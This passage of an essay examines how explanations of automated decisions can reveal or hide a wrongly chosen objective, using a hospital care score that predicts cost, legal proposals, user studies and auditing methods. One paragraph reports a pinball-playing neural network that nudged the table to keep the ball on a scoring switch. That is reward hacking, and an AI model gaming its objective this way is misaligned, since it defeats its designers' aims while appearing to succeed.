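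Someone has to write these records before the dispute begins. Selbst has proposed an algorithmic impact statement, modelled on the environmental impact statements that American law introduced in 1970. The developers would publish a draft and invite comments. They would have to explain their choice of target, data and features, list the options they rejected and why, and predict the effects of each option, including doing nothing. In patient A's case, the developers might have had to compare the patients whom a cost forecast would admit with those whom a measure of illness would admit. The comparison could have revealed poor patients with many untreated conditions whom only the measure of illness would admit.

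Companies may not want to publish so much about their strategy. Selbst and Barocas therefore also consider private records that become available when someone sues or a regulator intervenes. The GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. Organisations can keep these assessments private, but they must consult the data protection authority if an assessment indicates a high risk to people's rights. Selbst and Barocas concede that some models will remain impossible to judge even with good records.

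### A right to the reasons for a rule

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a proprietary model to identify poorly performing teachers. Some teachers lost their jobs and could find nobody to tell them why. Their colleague Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people in this position have a moral right to two kinds of explanation. A *causal* explanation describes what generally leads to a good result under the rules, so that they can plan. A *normative* explanation states the rule and gives the main reasons for thinking it appropriate.

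She bases this right on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan around them and challenge mistakes, especially in powerful institutions they can't avoid. To challenge a mistake, they often need the normative explanation. Some employers, for instance, check applicants' credit scores to judge whether they are trustworthy. An applicant who learns only that her credit score counted against her is unlikely to know that the employer was using it to measure trustworthiness, or that it is probably a bad measure. If the employer had to tell her why it used the score, she could reply that hers fell because of a hospital bill.

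Sometimes publishing the rule is enough. Vredenburgh describes an Australian government system that looked for people who had received too much in welfare benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. If a fruit picker earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six, the system would treat her as earning $1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no income and was entitled to benefits. It could then send her a notice for a debt she didn't owe. Once campaigners publicised the method, anyone with seasonal work could see why average income was a bad proxy for income in a particular fortnight, and people were able to correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own cases. A public statement that the nursing programme's score forecasts next year's spending might have had a similar effect.

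The right to explanation that Vredenburgh defends is fairly modest. An organisation would have to state its rules in broad terms and give its main reasons, but it wouldn't have to convince every reasonable person that the rules were right. She thinks this keeps the burden on organisations tolerable, since many laws already require them to give reasons.

Vredenburgh also wants people to have free access to experts and advocates, because few can evaluate such reasons alone. Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, had help from his father, a retired lawyer who filed the complaint for him. Most people who failed the same personality test would probably never have complained. Even a good explanation is of little use without a way to appeal, so she treats the right to an explanation as one of several rights that have to work together.

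### Whose reasons are they?

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2023) doubts that opaque automated systems can provide the explanations that a right to explanation requires. In one of her examples, a bank refuses someone a mortgage because she has no long-term loan history. The applicant might reasonably ask why that mattered. A loan history may be good evidence that people use credit responsibly, or it may matter only because people who have one tend to be better off. The second reason would arguably be less fair and could entrench inequality.

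To tell these apart, the applicant needs to know why the factor was used. Taylor thinks asking an automated system for its reasons is like asking a cloud why it rained on you. The company may have reasons, but it often keeps them secret. Making companies disclose them would require far more openness from banks and hospitals than anyone ever expected of human bank managers. She therefore questions whether there is a right to explanation at all.

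Her comparison with a cloud is a good argument against asking the model for reasons, but a weaker one against asking about its objective. A computer may have selected loan history by itself, in which case nobody had a reason for choosing it. But people decided what the computer should predict, and someone can ask them why. The remaining obstacle is secrecy, which legislators and courts can address.

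Taylor would prefer to judge automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, she argues, people can object without knowing how that came about. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think. Taylor admits it is unclear how well judging outcomes can serve all the aims people had for explanations. One difficulty is that people must know the purpose of a decision to recognise a bad outcome. Giving most of the places in a nursing programme to patients with high medical bills may be a failure if the programme is for the sickest patients, but a success if it is meant to reduce the bills.

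John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than human officials, whose real thinking is often obscure too. They thought decision tools should provide the kind of reasons people give each other to justify their actions, rather than an account of how the tools work internally.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) go further and argue that what really matters to people is a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation. They distinguish a *motivating reason*, which moves someone to act, from a *normative reason*, which counts in favour of the action. In one example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows that the transfusion service will test it and he can't be bothered to see his doctor. These reasons explain his behaviour but don't justify it, since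 he could have seen his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

Babic and colleagues think that methods such as LIME are meant to provide something like a motivating reason but don't. They would rather ask for normative reasons, as an appeal court does. The court examines the grounds that the trial judge gave and doesn't usually try to find out what the judge was really thinking. In their view, people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody understands how it works.

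This approach can lead directly to questions about the objective. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first, judging sickness by measurements such as fever or lung capacity. The hospital then finds that it refuses black patients four times as often as white ones. Its justification may hold if the white patients really are sicker, but if the measurements miss illness in black patients, the hospital isn't treating the sickest patients first.

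Their case for doing without explanations is less convincing. They describe a transparent rule for allocating organs that is fair except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. They use this example to argue that understanding a rule doesn't guarantee trust in it. This is true, but people can distrust this rule for the right reason only because they know what it is. A hospital that kept the rule secret could have given an excellent justification based on medical need without mentioning cars.

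The comparison with appeal courts also has a weakness. Babic and colleagues explain that an American appeal court usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact. Whether spending is a good sign of illness is a question of fact, so a review of this kind could leave out what patient A most needs someone to examine.

### When a justification is a rationalization

The hospital could tell patient A that the score is based on chronic conditions and recent use of care, which are both recognised signs of illness. This explanation is a rationalization, although it is a respectable argument for the formula, since the formula contains those factors and weights only because they forecast spending well. The person who wrote the explanation might believe it if nobody had told her what the developers trained the model to predict.

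Babic and colleagues accept that organisations can invent justifications, and that some justifications only placate people. An experiment by Zhou and Joachims suggests how easy inventing them can be, since they found plausible reasons for either decision in about two thirds of their cases. Babic and colleagues argue, however, that a decision-maker who must give a justification at least makes a claim that others can examine.

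This reply is stronger when the justification concerns the objective, because a hospital can find a different reason for every patient it refuses but should have only one account of what the score predicts and why. If it tells patients that the score measures illness and tells its insurers that the score identifies expensive cases, a journalist who obtains both statements can ask which is true.

If the developers wrote a memo when they chose the label, they also can't have tailored it to patient A's complaint. But an honest memo may contain a poor reason. Patchy medical records would explain why the developers chose spending, but they wouldn't show that spending is a good measure of illness. A team could also choose a target out of laziness and happen to choose well. The memo is useful mainly because it records the team's assumptions, which someone can then check.

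A deployer can also defend its objective by changing the stated purpose. If patient A proves that the score predicts cost, the hospital may answer that the programme was always meant to prevent expensive admissions. Purposes do sometimes change after a system is built. Selbst and Barocas note that the developers of COMPAS designed it to identify people who would need more social services after leaving prison, but that courts came to use it to decide whom to detain before trial. Justifying the first use doesn't justify the second. So it helps to establish the purpose from leaflets, funding applications or legislation before asking about the score.

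### Questions to put to a deployer

Patient A's request for an explanation may already have given her some answers about the predicted quantity, the label and the choice between alternatives. She or an advocate can judge those answers by asking four questions.

1. **What does the system predict?** The answer should name something that people can look up afterwards, such as the total payments for a patient's care in a year. "Need" and "suitability" fail this test.

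2. **What does that quantity stand in for?** The deployer should be able to complete the sentence "We predict this because we care about that." If the two differ, it helps to ask who would do badly on the first and well on the second. In the nursing programme, these are sick people who can't afford care or can't get to a clinic. For a lender that predicts profit but claims to look for reliable borrowers, they might be people who repay early and so pay little interest. If the two are the same, any remaining disagreement is probably about the purpose itself.

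3. **Which alternatives did the builders reject, and why?** Missing data, privacy and expense can all be good reasons for using an imperfect measure. The deployer should then be able to say roughly how much worse the measure is, and whether the reason still applies. Medical records that were patchy when the developers built the system may be complete by now. It is also informative if the builders never considered an alternative.

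4. **What evidence links the proxy to the purpose?** The accuracy of the model is not an answer, because it concerns only the proxy. The deployer needs to have compared the proxy with a separate measure of what it cares about, among the kind of people it makes decisions about. It should also have checked groups for whom the proxy might work differently. For example, the hospital could take patients with the same predicted cost and see whether those who live far from a clinic have more chronic conditions than those who live nearby. If it has never done anything of the kind, it doesn't know whether its objective serves the programme's purpose, and patient A can reasonably ask it to find out.

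## Whether people notice errors when they are shown explanations

Patient A will ask the hospital those questions only if something makes her suspicious. To study how often explanations make people suspicious, researchers have shown them explanations from systems with a known fault. The fault can be in a single prediction, in the rule the model has learned, or in the objective. Most experiments put it in a prediction or a rule, so they provide only indirect evidence about wrong objectives.

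### An apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested whether people who can see a model's formula are better at spotting its mistakes. The participants, 3,800 online workers in the United States, estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw its formula, which in the simpler version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone in an experiment judged the same apartments and got the same predictions.

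The formula didn't include the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, and this flaw in the rule caused an error in a single prediction: it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people, in which the researchers divided the prices by ten to make them more typical of the country, had the same result. The participants who saw the simpler formula understood it well, since they were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were still worse at noticing that the prediction was wrong.

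Two changes removed this disadvantage. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they heard about the model. Those who then saw its formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who didn't. In the fourth, some participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model's price more than people without the warning, and seeing the formula no longer made a clear difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula's numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

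Patient A could copy the third experiment by writing down, before she opens her letter, how ill she thinks she is compared with the patients the programme is for. But the error in her case is harder to notice. Unlike a home with three bathrooms and one bedroom, which looks odd to anyone who stops to think about it, a low number of hospital visits doesn't look odd in the file of someone who has been refused extra care.

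### Faults that the reader doesn't suspect

The wolf and husky test that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016 encouraged many researchers to think that explanations expose bad rules. The example favours that view, because anyone can see the snow in the photos and knows that it shouldn't affect the classification.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when readers don't know which false clue to look for. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the models relied on a meaningless signal that the researchers had planted in the training pictures, so the fault was in the rule the models had learned. The researchers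 warned only some participants that there might be such a signal. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted parts of the picture | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led unwarned readers to reject a faulty model. This may be slightly harsh, since two of the three methods lowered the median rating by a point compared with the sound model, and some readers probably sensed that something was wrong. But a rating of 3 indicates indifference, and people who are indifferent to a decision seldom appeal against it. Only readers who had both a warning and scores for named concepts rejected the faulty model.

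That method measures how much a model depends on concepts chosen in advance, so it helps a reader only if someone has already thought of the right concept. The other methods can also raise false alarms. In tests without human readers, highlighting often pointed to the planted signal even when the model did not use it.

An equivalent warning for patient A would be a sentence such as "Check whether this score is really about money." Without it, she would have to think of that possibility herself while reading a letter about her health.

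### Recognising unfairness and accepting it anyway

People can notice some faults without being warned, because they already have strong views about them. In *Explaining Models* (2019), Dodge, Liao and colleagues showed 160 online workers predictions of whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Half of the participants saw predictions from a model that gave weight to race, and half saw predictions from one from which the researchers had removed most of this bias. Each participant rated how fairly the software had made its predictions for six defendants, scoring each from 1 to 7. Two of the six defendants were so close to the borderline that race could change the prediction.

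The researchers compared *global* explanations, which describe the whole model or its training data, with *local* ones, which explain the prediction for one defendant. Local explanations produced a bigger gap in fairness ratings between the borderline cases and the rest, so they were better at exposing unfairness in particular decisions. The most explicit kind was a counterfactual saying that the software would have made the opposite prediction if the defendant had been a different race.

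This counterfactual alarmed only people who already thought it unfair to use race. The third of participants who thought using race was fair, or had no strong view, didn't rate the biased model as any less fair than the corrected one. An explanation can't reveal a fault to someone who doesn't consider it one, and the same must be true of objectives. A reader who thinks a nursing programme ought to save the hospital money could learn that it predicts cost and see nothing wrong.

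In their comments, a few participants questioned the data behind the predictions, and almost all of these participants had seen explanations that reported what had happened to similar defendants in the past. One thought the recorded share of black defendants who did not reoffend was too low and wrote, "I think the percentage may be higher in reality". This participant was questioning the label, which is very close to questioning the objective. Such explanations may help because it is hard to report past outcomes without naming the outcome. If the hospital wrote to patient A that similar patients had gone on to cost $8,200 a year on average, she would know at once that the score was about cost.

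Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied what people decide as well as what they notice. Their 350 participants, also online workers in the United States, judged whether borrowers would repay small loans on time, with help from a model that predicted on-time repayment for 60 percent of the men but only 40 percent of the women. For some participants, the model used the borrower's gender. For others, it used the borrower's university and counted attending a women's college against the borrower. In both versions, the fault was again in the model's rule. Along with the prediction, 206 participants saw a chart of how much each factor had counted, and the other 144 saw only the prediction.

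People were more likely to say that the model was unfair when the chart showed gender, but not when it showed the university. But in both cases, people who saw the chart accepted fewer women than people who saw no explanation. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have helped people rationalise the unfair predictions instead of challenging them.

The charts also made people's decisions more accurate. However, the researchers had assigned genders to real loan records so that women repaid late more often than men, and their measure of accuracy reflected this difference. Someone who copied the model's bias would therefore have scored well. If an experiment measures only accuracy, an explanation can look helpful because it leads people to repeat a fault in the labels.

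Halfway through, the researchers told everyone that the model favoured men. They also told some of the participants who saw universities which ones were attended mostly by women. In the university groups, the explanatory charts became useful once participants knew how university related to gender. They then recognised the unfairness and accepted more women. Without the charts, participants given both facts were more likely to call the model unfair, but their decisions didn't become significantly fairer.

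In a later experiment, participants didn't have to discover the model's fault because the explanation showed it to them. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without legal training to grant or deny parole. The participants decided without help at one stage, with a recommendation at another, and with both a recommendation and a chart of the model's supposed racial bias at another. The researchers made up the recommendations and the charts, and the recommendations were right half the time.

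The average gap between a participant's accuracy for black and for white prisoners was 27 percentage points without help, 17 with recommendations, and 11 with both recommendations and charts. But participants judged 8, 16 and 32 cases in the three stages, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer cases. Someone who was right 60 percent of the time for both groups, which is about how accurate the participants were throughout, would have average gaps of roughly 28, 20 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation they ran beforehand ruled out this problem, but these gaps are so close to the observed ones that the experiment is weak evidence that the charts helped.

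### Whether explanations make unfair systems seem fair

Critics of explanations worry more about readers who are reassured by them than about readers who miss a fault. Some evidence suggests that explanations do reassure people in general. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) summarises research in which explanations made automated decisions seem fairer and closer to human decisions. This is a good result if the decisions are fair. To find out whether explanations also reassure people about unfair decisions, researchers have to vary the fairness of the system as well as the explanation.

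The experiments had mixed results. In the loan experiment, explanations that revealed the use of gender made the model seem less fair, while those that mentioned only universities had no significant effect. In the experiment on reoffending, global explanations further increased confidence among people who already trusted machine learning. Whether readers see a factor they object to seems to matter most, and the results don't support the claim that any explanation will make an unfair system look good. A letter explaining a decision by a system with a wrong objective may contain no such factor, so these results suggest that, at best, the letter won't reassure people much.

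People can also be satisfied with an explanation that tells them little. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023) cites an experiment by Lu and colleagues on credit decisions, in which people were less satisfied with a decision tree they could easily follow than with explanations that did not reveal how the model worked. Organisations that choose explanations by asking customers which they like may well choose uninformative ones.

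Explanations that make people more distrustful also don't help much, unless people distrust the system more when something is wrong with it. Goyal and colleagues describe a study by Schoeffer and colleagues in which explanations that highlighted features like gender made a system seem less fair and led people to overrule it more often, even when this made the results less fair.

### Why a refused person may look in the wrong place

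Someone might read a letter like patient A's and miss the problem for at least three plausible reasons. She may not know what to look for, an explanation that the dog-breed and loan experiments support fairly directly. She may be relieved to have any reason and look no further, or the letter may lead her to focus on her own shortcomings.

Relief is the hardest of these to establish. One participant in the experiment on reoffending wrote, "The rationale is so basic (no prior offenses) that it has to be fair". That sounds like someone who hears a sensible reason and stops looking, but it is only one comment, and the researchers didn't measure relief. The participants were also judging strangers, so the researchers couldn't have observed how people feel when they get a reason after waiting weeks for a decision about themselves.

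*Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* argues that people care about explanations mainly as evidence of whether a decision was fair, and that they judge fairness partly by what was under their control. If a lender tells an applicant that a higher salary would have got her the loan, she has some evidence that the lender treated her fairly, since she could perhaps have earned more. The paper presents this as a good reason to give such explanations. But they can mislead someone trying to find out whether a system's objective is wrong, because a badly chosen objective can also depend on things that people control.

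The paper also describes an effect called blame blocking. If a driver hits someone because his brakes failed, people blame him less once they learn that a mechanic had botched a repair the day before. By analogy, an applicant who blames her spending habits for a refusal may be less inclined to blame the lender. The paper is a philosophical analysis and doesn't test this on rejected applicants.

An experiment on recourse shows how strongly an explanation can direct attention. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) asked people to act as career counsellors for students who were short of money and had been turned down for internships. The researchers planted no fault for participants to find. Participants chose courses to get each student accepted as soon as possible. For some students, they saw a counterfactual,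 which listed the skill levels that would have been enough. For others, they saw a ranked list of the three most important skills.

The analysis of the first experiment included 100 participants. Their course plans succeeded 78.5 percent of the time with counterfactuals and 77.2 percent with lists. When the courses in the counterfactual took three semesters but another combination would have taken two, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.47 with lists. Most people had followed the counterfactual. Still, 74 percent preferred it to the list. In a later experiment, Upadhyay and colleagues offered two counterfactuals at once. This led to more acceptances, but plans were still slower than with the list when the timetable conflicted with the advice.

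These participants knew that speed mattered and earned a bonus for it, yet many didn't look beyond the suggested path. People who overlook a quicker way to satisfy a rule seem unlikely to ask whether the rule has the right aim. But the experiment didn't test this, and it gave participants no reason to doubt the employer.

It would be better to study people who have actually been refused. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) comes somewhat closer to this than most studies. It reports workshops in which 60 members of the public in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States discussed imaginary systems for credit scoring, job applications, stroke diagnosis and law enforcement. Participants saw AI as good at mechanical tasks but too rigid for morally complex judgements, and the paper concludes that people value "negotiability", meaning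 room to go beyond the formal criteria. The workshops did not include a planted fault for participants to find. But if patient A shares their attitude, she may ask for an exception instead of questioning the objective.

### What helps readers catch errors

In these experiments, readers caught faults mainly when they already had something to check the explanation against, such as an estimate they had made earlier, a warning, or a firm belief that race shouldn't count. Independent evidence also seems to help. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 online workers checked factual claims with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong, so the errors were in single predictions. Participants overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as their most useful source, whether or not the advice was right and whether or not they saw an explanation.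 Those who said they relied more on the system tended to use its explanations more, while those who relied on it less tended to use the evidence. This doesn't prove that explanations increase reliance, since people who already trust a system may just prefer to read them.

Outside evidence can prompt someone to question a decision. In a case that the Los Angeles Times reported in 2016, and that *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* retells, Bank of America refused a credit card to a man named Joseph. His FICO score was 820, which is excellent on the most familiar American credit scale. The bank's letter mentioned a different score from a company called SageStream. Joseph asked the company how it had calculated that score but got no satisfactory answer. He had good reason to ask because he could compare two scores that were meant to measure much the same thing. Patient A has only one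 score, but she could compare it with her doctor's opinion.

Expertise doesn't always help people notice errors. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a study by Yacoby and colleagues in which judges at first misunderstood counterfactual explanations of risk scores, then ignored them and decided cases from their own knowledge. In another study they describe, by Lee and Chew, both clinicians and lay people relied less on wrong assessments of a physical condition when they saw counterfactuals than when they saw feature-based explanations. The type of explanation can matter, but it isn't clear that any one type is best.

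On average, explanations don't seem to improve people's decisions much. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites an analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI, about half of which provided explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. This average can hide cases where explanations help a great deal, and it mostly concerns people who use a system to decide about others. It is little evidence of whether people can work out what a system is for.

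### An experiment with a wrong objective

None of the experiments described so far asked readers to judge whether the developers had trained a model to predict the right thing. To test whether people can do this, researchers could train two models on the same patient records, one to predict next year's cost and the other to predict illness as doctors rate it. Each participant would play a patient who has been refused a place in a programme for the sickest patients. Half would get a letter explaining a decision by the cost model, and half a letter explaining a decision by the illness model. All the letters would be faithful, and the researchers would produce them by a single method fixed in advance.

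The two models should be about equally accurate at predicting their own labels. Otherwise, participants might notice that one model is inaccurate and get credit for noticing a bad objective. The models must also differ enough to produce different letters at least sometimes. If they had the same formula, as in patient A's town and the town with free care, even a perfect reader could only guess.

The choice of patients also affects the results. If both models refuse a patient, the refusal itself provides no clue, so any success must come from the letter. But the people a cost objective harms most are very ill patients whom only the cost model refuses, and for them the refusal is itself a clue. The researchers should include both kinds of patient and report the results separately.

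Before asking about objectives, the researchers should have participants write down what they think of the decision and what they would do next. Asking about objectives first would act as a warning, like the one in the dog-breed experiment. The written answers would also help test the proposed mechanisms. A participant who plans to see her doctor more often is taking the rule as given, while one who asks what the score measures has started to question it. Participants would then say whether they think the system predicts cost or illness, and receive a small payment for a correct answer.

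Different groups could receive different amounts of help:

| What the participant gets | What the group would help to show |
|---|---|
| The refusal only | How suspicious people are without an explanation |
| The refusal and the letter | Whether a faithful explanation helps |
| The same, after writing down who should get a place | Whether it helps to form a view first |
| The same as the second group, with advice to ask what the score predicts | Whether people fail because they don't know what to look for |
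| The same as the second group, with the name of the label | Whether people recognise a wrong objective when they are told what it is |

The main result should be the difference between the two kinds of letter in the share of people who question the objective. Suppose 60 percent of people with letters from the cost model question it, but so do 55 percent of those with letters from the illness model. The 60 percent alone would look impressive, but the letters would have made people suspicious of the objective without giving them much information about it. Reliably detecting a difference between 50 and 60 percent would require nearly 400 people for each kind of letter within a group, so the whole experiment would need almost 4,000.

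Guo and colleagues test whether a low score is due to the readers or to the information they were given, by comparing people's scores with how well an ideal reader could do with the same information. Suppose again that 80 percent of letters from cost models mention spending, against 40 percent of letters from illness models. An ideal reader would answer "cost" whenever a letter mentioned spending and "illness" otherwise, and would be right 70 percent of the time. If real readers were right 60 percent of the time, they would have achieved half of the improvement over guessing that is possible from a single letter. Better training could bring them closer to 70 percent, but they would need more information to exceed it.

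The participants should include patient advocates, doctors and people who have been refused care, credit or benefits. The group that is told the name of the label may be the most informative. If most of that group still think a model that predicts cost is a reasonable way to find the sickest patients, disclosing the label won't be enough, and people will also need to be told why some patients cost little.

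## Combining explanations from many cases

Patient A has only her own letter, so she can't tell whether the reason in it is typical. A patients' association or a regulator that collects many letters can compare them and sometimes work out the rule that produced them.

Suppose the hospital gives patient A both of her counterfactuals and confirms that they are the smallest changes that would have worked. Another $2,250 of spending would have been exactly enough. Two more conditions would also have been enough, but one would not. If the rule is *linear*, meaning that each factor adds points at a constant rate, one condition must count for at least $1,125 of past spending and less than $2,250. The range is this wide because conditions are counted in whole numbers.

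Comparing Patient A's letter with a second patient's shows how much one condition counts relative to past spending. The second patient also spent $4,000 but has 6 conditions, so she scores 9.2, and the hospital tells her that spending of $5,000 would have been enough. Patient A, who has one condition fewer, needed $6,250, so one condition counts as much as $1,250 of past spending.

Patient B has 3 conditions and spent $9,000. She scores 3 + 0.8 × 9 = 10.2, and the programme admits her. If the hospital explained admissions as well as refusals, she would learn that she needed to have spent at least $8,750. This fits the exchange rate, because she has two fewer conditions than patient A and needs $2,500 more in spending. The match is also some evidence that the rule is linear.

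The programme accepted patient B, who has three conditions, and refused patient A, who has five, because patient B had spent more. Whether this proves patient A's case depends on what spending stands for. Patient B's three conditions might include kidney failure, while patient A's five might all be mild. In the town with free care, spending would partly reflect severity, which a count of conditions doesn't capture, so the programme there could be right to prefer patient B. In patient A's town, patient B may have spent more only because of better insurance.

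*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calls a property of a model *testable* if any two models that give the same answer for every possible input must share it. Whether spending affects the score is testable, but the objective isn't, because the two towns use the same formula with different objectives. More letters therefore won't show whether the objective is wrong, and an auditor needs information from outside the model.

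Members of a pool can supply some of this information, because they know things the hospital never recorded. They can report how far they live from a clinic, or whether they missed appointments because of cost. If most of the refused patients with five or more conditions had gone without care they couldn't afford, that would be good evidence that spending understates their illness.

### Sorting thousands of explanations

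The care programme applies one short formula to everyone. A complicated model may in effect use different rules for different cases, and nobody can read thousands of explanations to find them all. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, devised a method for this called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching people's reactions.)

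SpRAy starts with a feature attribution for each picture, a heatmap of the areas that counted towards the model's answer. It shrinks the heatmaps to the same size and groups similar ones into clusters. A statistical measure of how well the clusters separate suggests how many distinct strategies the model has. A person then looks at examples from each cluster and judges whether the strategy makes sense.

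SpRAy found four strategies in a model that recognised horses in photographs. One was based on the presence of a horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two were based on a source tag, a bit of text in the corner, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which had gone unnoticed in a widely used collection of almost 10,000 images. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". SpRAy also revealed that a second model recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that made the pictures square, a fault the researchers had missed when they examined that model's heatmaps by hand.

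Both faults were in the rule, since "horse" and "aeroplane" were the right things to predict. Another of their examples is much closer to a wrong objective. A neural network had learned to play a pinball video game by maximising its score, and its heatmaps didn't highlight the flippers. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the network nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. This met its objective very well, but a real pinball machine would have ended the game after a few such nudges. The heatmaps gave the researchers the clue, but they already knew the network's objective and how people play pinball, whereas Patient A doesn't know her programme's objective.

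Researchers still use SpRAy. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), for instance, applied it to models that classify brain scans. But Delzer and Bender (2026) got discouraging results when they re-tested it on nine versions of five image datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. In most versions, only 1 or 2 percent of the images were cases that would expose the false clue. They got usable results for five versions, and consistently accurate ones only for artificial pictures in which the false clue was background brightness. In one set of faces, SpRAy put 30 pictures into a group that should have held 10, and only 6 of the 30 belonged there. In another, it sorted people by background colour instead of by the planted clue, gender.

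Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew most of the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know what to look for could have done the same. This seriously limits anyone investigating a wrong objective, because the people the objective harms most may be a small group, such as very ill patients who rarely see a doctor.

Clustering the explanations would add almost nothing for patient A's programme, because the programme scores everyone with one linear formula, so grouping similar explanations just groups similar patients.

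### Comparing the reasons that two groups receive

An investigator who already suspects that some group is losing out can compare its explanations with everyone else's. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *PreCoF*, do this by counting. For each refused person and each factor *j*, their method tries a range of other values for that factor and records whether changing it alone would reverse the decision. CoF(*j*, group) is the share of the group's refused members for whom it would, and

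PreCoF(*j*) = CoF(*j*, protected group) − CoF(*j*, everyone else)

Their toy example has ten pupils and a model that predicts failure for anyone who attends School 2 or has a low IQ. The model predicts that four girls and three boys will fail. Changing schools would change the prediction to a pass for all four girls but only one of the three boys, so PreCoF for school is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. PreCoF for hobbies is zero because the model doesn't use them.

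Hobbies are a useful test because, in this example, they differ between boys and girls even more than schools do. Goethals and colleagues show that an established method, which uses only the decisions and the pupils' data, would attribute the whole gap between boys and girls to hobbies. The counterfactuals identify the factor the model actually used.

The method gave a similar result on real school records. A model without access to gender predicted above-average grades for 65 percent of the boys and 53 percent of the girls, although the girls actually had higher grades on average. The school a student attended stood out in the girls' explanations, and more of the girls attended the school with the lower average. Goethals and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide whether a factor like this is justified.

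In the care programme, an investigator could compare refused patients who live far from a clinic with those who live near one. Suppose the highest spending the method tries is $7,000, which is worth 5.6 points. Raising spending alone would then admit refused patients with 5 or more conditions and nobody else. If 70 percent of the distant patients are in this group but only 30 percent of the nearby ones are, PreCoF for spending is 40 percentage points. In the free-care town, most distant patients with that many conditions would have received care and so already have a place. The gap is therefore some evidence that the objective is wrong in patient A's town, unless the distant patients' conditions are milder.

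PreCoF can also mislead. In data on young offenders, Goethals and colleagues found that every factor appeared more often in the explanations of defendants who weren't African American. Those defendants were closer to the decision boundary, so a single change more often reversed the prediction. A group that a system treats very badly may therefore have the fewest explanations to count. One remedy is to compare similar people. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) matches credit applicants of similar merit from different groups and checks whether their explanations agree.

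The method also requires someone to test every factor for every person. If an association has only the letters that a hospital chose to send, a count of the reasons in them partly reflects the hospital's choice of scale. The hospital could also make the comparison look fair on purpose. *Explain it in the Same Way!* (2022) describes an algorithm that makes counterfactuals about equally demanding for different groups without changing the model, and the approach in *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) is also meant to even out the advice that groups receive. Both are intended to give everyone a fair chance of recourse, but an investigator who compared such letters would see a smaller difference between the groups than the model actually makes.

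### One sentence for many patients

Other researchers summarise counterfactuals by finding one change that would improve the prediction for most people in a subgroup. Using census data on incomes, *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (2023) found that a managerial job with overtime would have given 72 percent of the men in one subgroup the better prediction. It found no effective change for the women in that subgroup.

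The size of the subgroups matters. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of methods for producing counterfactuals, reports that a single rule for a whole population often works badly and that rules for subgroups do better. *FACEGroup* (2024) warns that an average for a large group can hide a smaller group that faces much higher barriers. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) chooses the subgroups automatically with a small decision tree that assigns one change to each. It searches for the best trade-offs between how easy the changes are and how many people they work for.

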